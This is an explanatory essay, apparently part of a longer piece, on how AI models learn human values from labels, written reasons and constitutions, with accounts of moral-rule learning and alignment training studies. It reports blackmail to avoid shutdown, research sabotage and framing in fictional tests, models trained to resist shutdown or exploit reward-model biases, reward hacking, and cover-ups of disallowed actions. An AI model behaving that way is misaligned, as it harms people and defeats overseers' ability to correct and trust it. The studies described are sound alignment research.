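In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a machine that makes a specified outcome happen but has no other information about what its user wants. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user wishes for her to be far from it. The machine blows up the building, which throws her body clear. Adding "alive" to the wish rules out that result but leaves others that are nearly as bad, and each fix reveals another unstated condition.

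"Value is Fragile" (2009) adds that leaving out one component of human values can ruin the result. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that has nearly all of them but lacks boredom. It might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

This claim is compatible with high predictive accuracy. Most pairs of films or chatbot replies differ in only a few ways that matter, so ten weights can predict many choices. A powerful optimizer searches far beyond such pairs and may find options where conditions missing from those weights determine what people prefer. The labels give little information about conditions that every option in the data satisfies, just as Alice's reward function didn't account for lava.

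The argument is weaker for a learner that has already learned a lot about people. Yudkowsky's claim is about the full description of human values, while a pretrained language model needs only the extra information that identifies those values within what it has learned. That could be a small amount even if the values are very complex. But the model's concept of what people value would have to be accurate in unfamiliar cases, and preference labels test it mainly in familiar ones.

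### Learning moral rules from a few examples

People readily infer simple moral rules from very little evidence, whatever the full structure of human values. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues explain this with the size principle. If two hypotheses fit the examples, the examples favour the one that covers fewer possibilities.

May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates the principle with dice. A friend has dice with six to ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it 12 times. Every roll is below 6. If there is one die of each kind, a die with s sides produces any particular sequence of 12 such rolls with probability

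P(rolls | s sides) = (1/s)^12

Since each die is equally likely at the start, dividing these numbers by their sum gives the probability of each one:

| Sides on the die | Probability after 12 rolls below 6 |
|---|---|
| 6 | 83.4% |
| 7 | 13.1% |
| 8 | 2.6% |
| 9 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.2% |

All five dice could have produced the rolls, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely as the ten-sided one.

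Moral rules can be nested in the same way. "Don't break promises" covers only a person's own acts, while "make sure promises aren't broken" also covers failing to stop other people from breaking theirs. Suppose half of all violations of the wider rule are things people do and half are things they allow. Each time a child hears an adult condemn something a person did, the odds in favour of the narrow rule double, so five such examples turn even odds into 32 to 1. The child can therefore infer the narrow rule without being told that it excludes things people allow.

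*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about this research, describes the new rules that the experiments used. Participants saw examples in which someone's action caused an outcome. They extended the rule to other actions and outcomes, but not to cases where someone failed to prevent the outcome.

In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that one example was enough for people to infer that a rule concerned acts. The size principle can't explain this alone, because a single example only doubles the odds under the assumption above. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have noticed that most rules concern acts and expect the next one to do so too. If nine in ten familiar rules concern acts, the odds start at 9 to 1 and a single example raises them to 18 to 1. This expectation is a learned prior over rules, much like the one a language model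 picks up in pretraining.

People also infer whom a rule applies to. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 480 adults and 120 children examples of members of one of two unfamiliar groups breaking a new rule. Adults and children aged 7 to 8 used the statistical evidence to judge whether the rule covered one group or both. Children aged 5 to 6 tended to apply it to everyone, whatever the evidence. Overall, people chose the wider rule more often than a Bayesian learner with no initial preference would have, so the size principle describes their reasoning only roughly.

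The principle also depends on how the examples arise. If the friend reported only rolls below 6 and kept quiet about the rest, 12 reports would be no evidence about the die. Preference labels have a similar limitation. Someone usually chooses the requests before the labeller applies any rule, so a topic's absence from the data is no evidence about whether the rule covers it. A person who assumed that the 208 old bird names were a random sample of what the speaker says would conclude that the habit applied only to birds. Fine-tuning trained GPT-4.1 only to produce the answers, so the choice of questions gave it no such reason to prefer the narrow rule.

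Most of these experiments involve rules that adults simply announce or enforce. May objects that much moral learning, especially in adults, doesn't work this way, and gives the example of Americans' changing attitudes to gay people. Many had accepted a general rule against same-sex relationships, then found that they loved and respected a daughter or friend who was in one. They noticed the inconsistency and gave up the rule. People can treat their own judgements of cases as evidence about what their principles should be. A model trained on their earlier labels would have learned the rule they later rejected.

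## Training on reasons and principles along with cases

A labeller can also write down why one reply is better. Most of the labeller's 1,000 labels fit both the truth rule and the length rule, but a note such as "the other reply gives the wrong dose" fits the truth rule much better. Suppose a labeller who judges by truth would write such a note 80% of the time, and one who judges by length only 5% of the time. Each note then multiplies the odds in favour of the truth rule by 16, so five notes would be enough to outweigh the odds of half a million to one in favour of the length rule from the earlier bit counts.

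Real models may not use reasons so efficiently. The most detailed evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It compared training on good behaviour alone with training on good behaviour and the reasons for it.

### Dilemmas and advice about dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to correct misbehavior that the Claude 4 models showed in fictional tests. In one test, a model reads a company's emails, learns that an engineer is about to shut the model down, and finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair. The models sometimes blackmailed the engineer. The main measure was the average rate of misbehavior across three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 22%.

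The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of dilemmas much like those in the test, keeping only transcripts in which the assistant made the right choice. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15%.

They then generated new replies with a system prompt that also told the assistant, for example, to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and deleted these added instructions before training. The assistant still made the right choice in every transcript, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation. Training on the best set of these replies cut misbehaviour to about 3%.

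In a third kind of data, the user faces the dilemma instead of the assistant. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network its automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, explains why the people responsible for the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of data (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
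|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, right choice | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, right choice with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice matched training on the larger set of test-like dilemmas in the tests, with about 1/28 of the data. It also did better on an automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. The audit matters more than the tests because a model trained on test-like cases might learn only how to behave in such tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways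 too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

All the main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the base models behind them. Kutasov and colleagues chose these older models because their pretraining ended before Anthropic published the tests, so the pretraining data could not have included descriptions of the tests. Anthropic has used the methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5 and reports improvements, but it has no systematic evidence on how the effects change with scale.

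### Whether the reasons carry the effect

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but their experiments support only the weaker claim that the content of the replies matters a great deal even when the choice stays the same.

The replies generated without extra instructions also contained reasons, so the comparison is between brief and thorough reasoning. In a published example of such a reply, the assistant refuses to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity and create unpredictable risks. The extra instructions may also have made the replies more open about uncertainty and more deferential to people. Differences in the amount of data are a less likely explanation, since the researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every set.

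The advice about ethical dilemmas had a similar complication, because rewriting a reply can improve its reasons, recommendation and tone together. A model drafted each reply under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, then compared the draft with the relevant section and rewrote it. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised misbehaviour only to 2%, which was within the margin of error. So nearly all the benefit depended on the rewriting. To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers would have to keep each recommendation and either remove its reasons or replace them with reasons written for another case.

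*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) replaced the explanations in prompts with mismatched ones. This generally lowered accuracy, though the models still did reasonably well. Explanations from a different subject were consistently harmful, while swapping explanations within a subject had varied effects, perhaps because a swapped explanation can still show how to approach the task. Both the content and the general form of an explanation therefore seem to matter, but this experiment involved no training.

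*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training small models to put final answers in a box, show concern for animal welfare, or resist shutdown. Training on the reason for a behaviour made the behaviour transfer better than training on examples alone. Reasons can apparently help bad rules spread too, since one of the behaviours was resisting shutdown.

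But reasons may not be necessary. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model by scoring its replies, without giving it written explanations to imitate. They generated difficult conversations about subjects such as health, law and engineering, each with criteria for judging whether a reply showed a trait such as honesty or caution. These conversations made up 5% of the training data. The model did better than one trained for equally long on standard data in 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53.

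Variety of subjects can't be the whole explanation, because training on conversations about health alone also improved results on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including one that measured cheating on impossible coding tasks. Jagadeesh and colleagues then kept the varied conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. Rewarding helpfulness produced no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits had significantly improved results on seven of them.

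This experiment is good evidence that judgements of cases can teach a broad tendency if they consistently follow suitable criteria. The criteria were written principles, but the model received them only through its scores, much as a reward model receives a labeller's rule only through labels. The scores may have favoured replies that gave good reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning was irrelevant. Part of the tendency was caution, as refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. But when neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

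More varied training data helps somewhat. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety conversations and made the system prompts more varied. Behaviour on the dilemma tests then improved faster during reinforcement learning, even though the tools were never useful for the task.

If training on reasons teaches a model a way of thinking, it should also help the model apply principles it has never seen. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trained five models to reflect on whether a reply follows whatever principles they are given. On principles absent from training, their replies won 82.5–94.7% of comparisons with replies from models that had the principles only in a system prompt. Against models prompted to reflect explicitly, they won 66.8–86.9%. The second comparison is more informative because both groups were instructed to reflect, but only one was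 trained to do so.

### Documents about the constitution

Developers can also teach a principle without attaching it to cases. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes in detail the values and behaviour the company intends for its general-purpose models. Kutasov and colleagues had language models write documents about it, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Some criticised the constitution. Others were stories about AI characters that follow it, with narration explaining why they act as they do. The researchers trained a base model first on these documents, then on a small, generic set of conversations that taught it to answer as an assistant.

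Training on more than 300 million tokens of documents, including some stories, cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A version with more emphasis on stories cut it from 65% to 19%. These results don't show whether training on documents or on advice is better. The final rates are higher than the rate after training on advice, but they come from a different starting point and only the blackmail test.

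The researchers suspected that the models were treating the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving like the AIs in science fiction. Some evidence came from a sabotage test in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they were right, the documents work by changing what the model expects an AI to do. The training stories were not about blackmail or similar tests, so the models probably weren't copying specific responses from them.

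A model could also memorize the constitution and recite it without following it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better recall of the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less often. Recall and behaviour could both improve because a model trained on more documents, so the correlation doesn't show that knowing the text changed the behaviour. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

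Models learned the facts less well from the same documents rewritten as questions and answers. But combining training on documents with training on conversations worked well. The benefits of both persisted through later reinforcement learning, which improved behaviour further.

Documents may help partly because they can link behaviours that would otherwise look unrelated. The clearest example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), which trained a model on documents describing many invented biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited biases that the documents described but the second stage had left out. These behaviours might have looked like separate habits without the documents, which linked them all under one short description, "do whatever the reward model favours". Kutasov and colleagues hoped the constitution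 would have the same effect, so that training on a few of Claude's intended traits would bring out the others.

### When documents have little effect

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a mostly negative result. The researchers trained a model similar in size to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well in fictional scenarios. The documents also explain why each AI rejected the alternative. The researchers trained a second copy on documents about AIs that choose badly, and a third copy skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in reasoning, with no safety training.

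On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. In more realistic chats, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples usually scored about the same, and at least as well as the one trained on neither. On agentic tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. Training on stories about AI misbehaviour may have made the subject more prominent to the models, however the stories ended.

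On the blackmail test, however, the documents about good behaviour did help, which agrees with Anthropic's result. The results may otherwise differ because many of Anthropic's documents discuss Claude's own constitution, while OpenAI's describe various fictional AIs. They may also differ because Anthropic's later training included examples of safe behaviour that could draw on what the documents had taught. Neither company tested these explanations.

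Documents can also change what a model says more than how it learns. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained models on documents that presented reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, as acceptable. They wanted to stop models that later learned to hack from becoming misaligned in other ways. The models described reward hacking favourably but still became broadly misaligned after learning to do it. Telling models during the later training that hacking was acceptable prevented this.

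Jose and Stastny found that documents steered later training predictably when they introduced new associations, but not when they had to override existing ones. The experiment by Marks and colleagues fits this pattern, because pretraining had given the model no strong expectations about invented biases. A constitution has to do both, because its details are new to the model but it also has to override associations the model formed from reading about AIs that misbehave.

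Even without such training, language models often fail to follow the principles they state, as *Self-CTRL* (2026) notes. The paper proposes training models to make the two consistent, either by changing the behaviour to fit the stated principle or by changing the statement to fit the behaviour. The second method produced rules that better predicted which requests a model would refuse. It makes a model's description of itself more accurate but doesn't make the model follow a better rule.

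Claude models also still misbehave at times. In December 2026, seven months after "Teaching Claude Why", Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had shown notable unwanted behaviour, including cyber exploits aimed at real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. These incidents don't show whether training on reasons works, because other parts of a model's training could have caused them. But they are consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' view that their methods are only part of the solution.

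### Conflicts between written principles

Written principles can conflict, so learning them fully may still not determine what a model should do. The same is true of principles extracted from labels. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their models to behave. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and generated more than 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other.

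One request was about whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities. Claude Opus 4's response supported the lower price as fairer, while GPT-4.1's stressed profitability. Among 12 models from four companies, at least two gave meaningfully different responses to over 220,000 requests. On more than 70,000, some responses favoured a value that others opposed.

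Some disagreement is unsurprising, since the companies want different things. The researchers also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five violated it 5 to 13 times as often on high-disagreement requests as on others. Many of these requests involved a direct contradiction or an unclear passage in the specification. For example, a user may ask for risky information that has legitimate uses in research. The model should assume good intentions under one principle, but others restrict what it may reveal. The models' choices in such cases seemed arbitrary.

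Even deciding whether a reply complied was difficult. Three language models judged the replies, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.42:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the judges would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.42 means they agreed 71% of the time. They often disagreed about what a principle meant. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro approved a reply that pushed back on a request, because the specification allows a model to act like a conscientious employee. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the same reply because the user had asked only for a change to some text.

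The requests were artificial, and the values came from Claude's conversations, so the figures don't show how often conflicts arise in ordinary use. Differences in pretraining could also explain part of the disagreement. But if two models apply the same contradictory principles differently, somebody has to decide which principle should take priority before more examples of correct obedience can help determine which model is right.

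### The wording of a rule and its purpose

A single principle can also fail to settle a case. Suppose the labeller writes down "prefer the truthful reply", and a user asks for a bedtime story about a talking fox. Taken literally, the principle might favour a reply explaining that foxes can't talk. But if the rule is meant to keep users from being misled, the story is fine.

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested which of the two models follow. One of their rules forbids dogs in a restaurant, and its stated purpose is to prevent noisy pets from disturbing customers. Four visits separate the wording from the purpose:

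| Who enters the restaurant | Breaks the wording | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A customer with a noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
| A customer with a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| A customer with a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| Two friends having lunch | No | No |

The middle two cases are diagnostic. Nunes and colleagues compared 115 people with four language models, using both published scenarios and new ones written after the models' training data ended. Participants rated how far they agreed that the visitor had broken the rule, on a scale from 1 to 7.

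Both the wording and the purpose of a rule affected the judgments of people and models. On the new scenarios, breaking the wording raised the models' ratings by about 2.6 to 3.5 points, and defeating the purpose by about 2.4 to 3.2. On the published scenarios, wording had a clearly larger effect than purpose. People also gave wording slightly less weight in the new scenarios, which the researchers had not expected. The models could not have memorized this shift, so matching it is good evidence that they were applying a general understanding of rules.

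Models differ in how much their judgements depend on a rule's wording and how much on its purpose. In a related test with yes-or-no answers and an instruction to reflect before replying, Claude 3 Opus classified 98% of cases that broke only the rule's wording as violations, compared with 24% of those that defeated only its purpose. For Gemini Pro 1.5, the figures were 70% and 49%. The same principle could therefore lead different models to behave differently in cases where its purpose matters.

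Some models also showed a human response to time limits that served no function for them. People rely more on a rule's purpose when they have only four seconds to answer, and more on its wording after a forced delay. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the same way when the prompt mentioned these time limits, although the limits did not change how long they could process the question. GPT-4o and an older Llama model did not. This shift was much less stable across prompts than the effects of wording and purpose.

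Giving models more room to reason usually made no detectable difference. Claude Sonnet 5 was one exception. As its reasoning effort rose from low to high, the effect of breaking the wording on its answers fell from 0.79 to 0.69, on a scale where 1 would mean that the wording alone decided every case.
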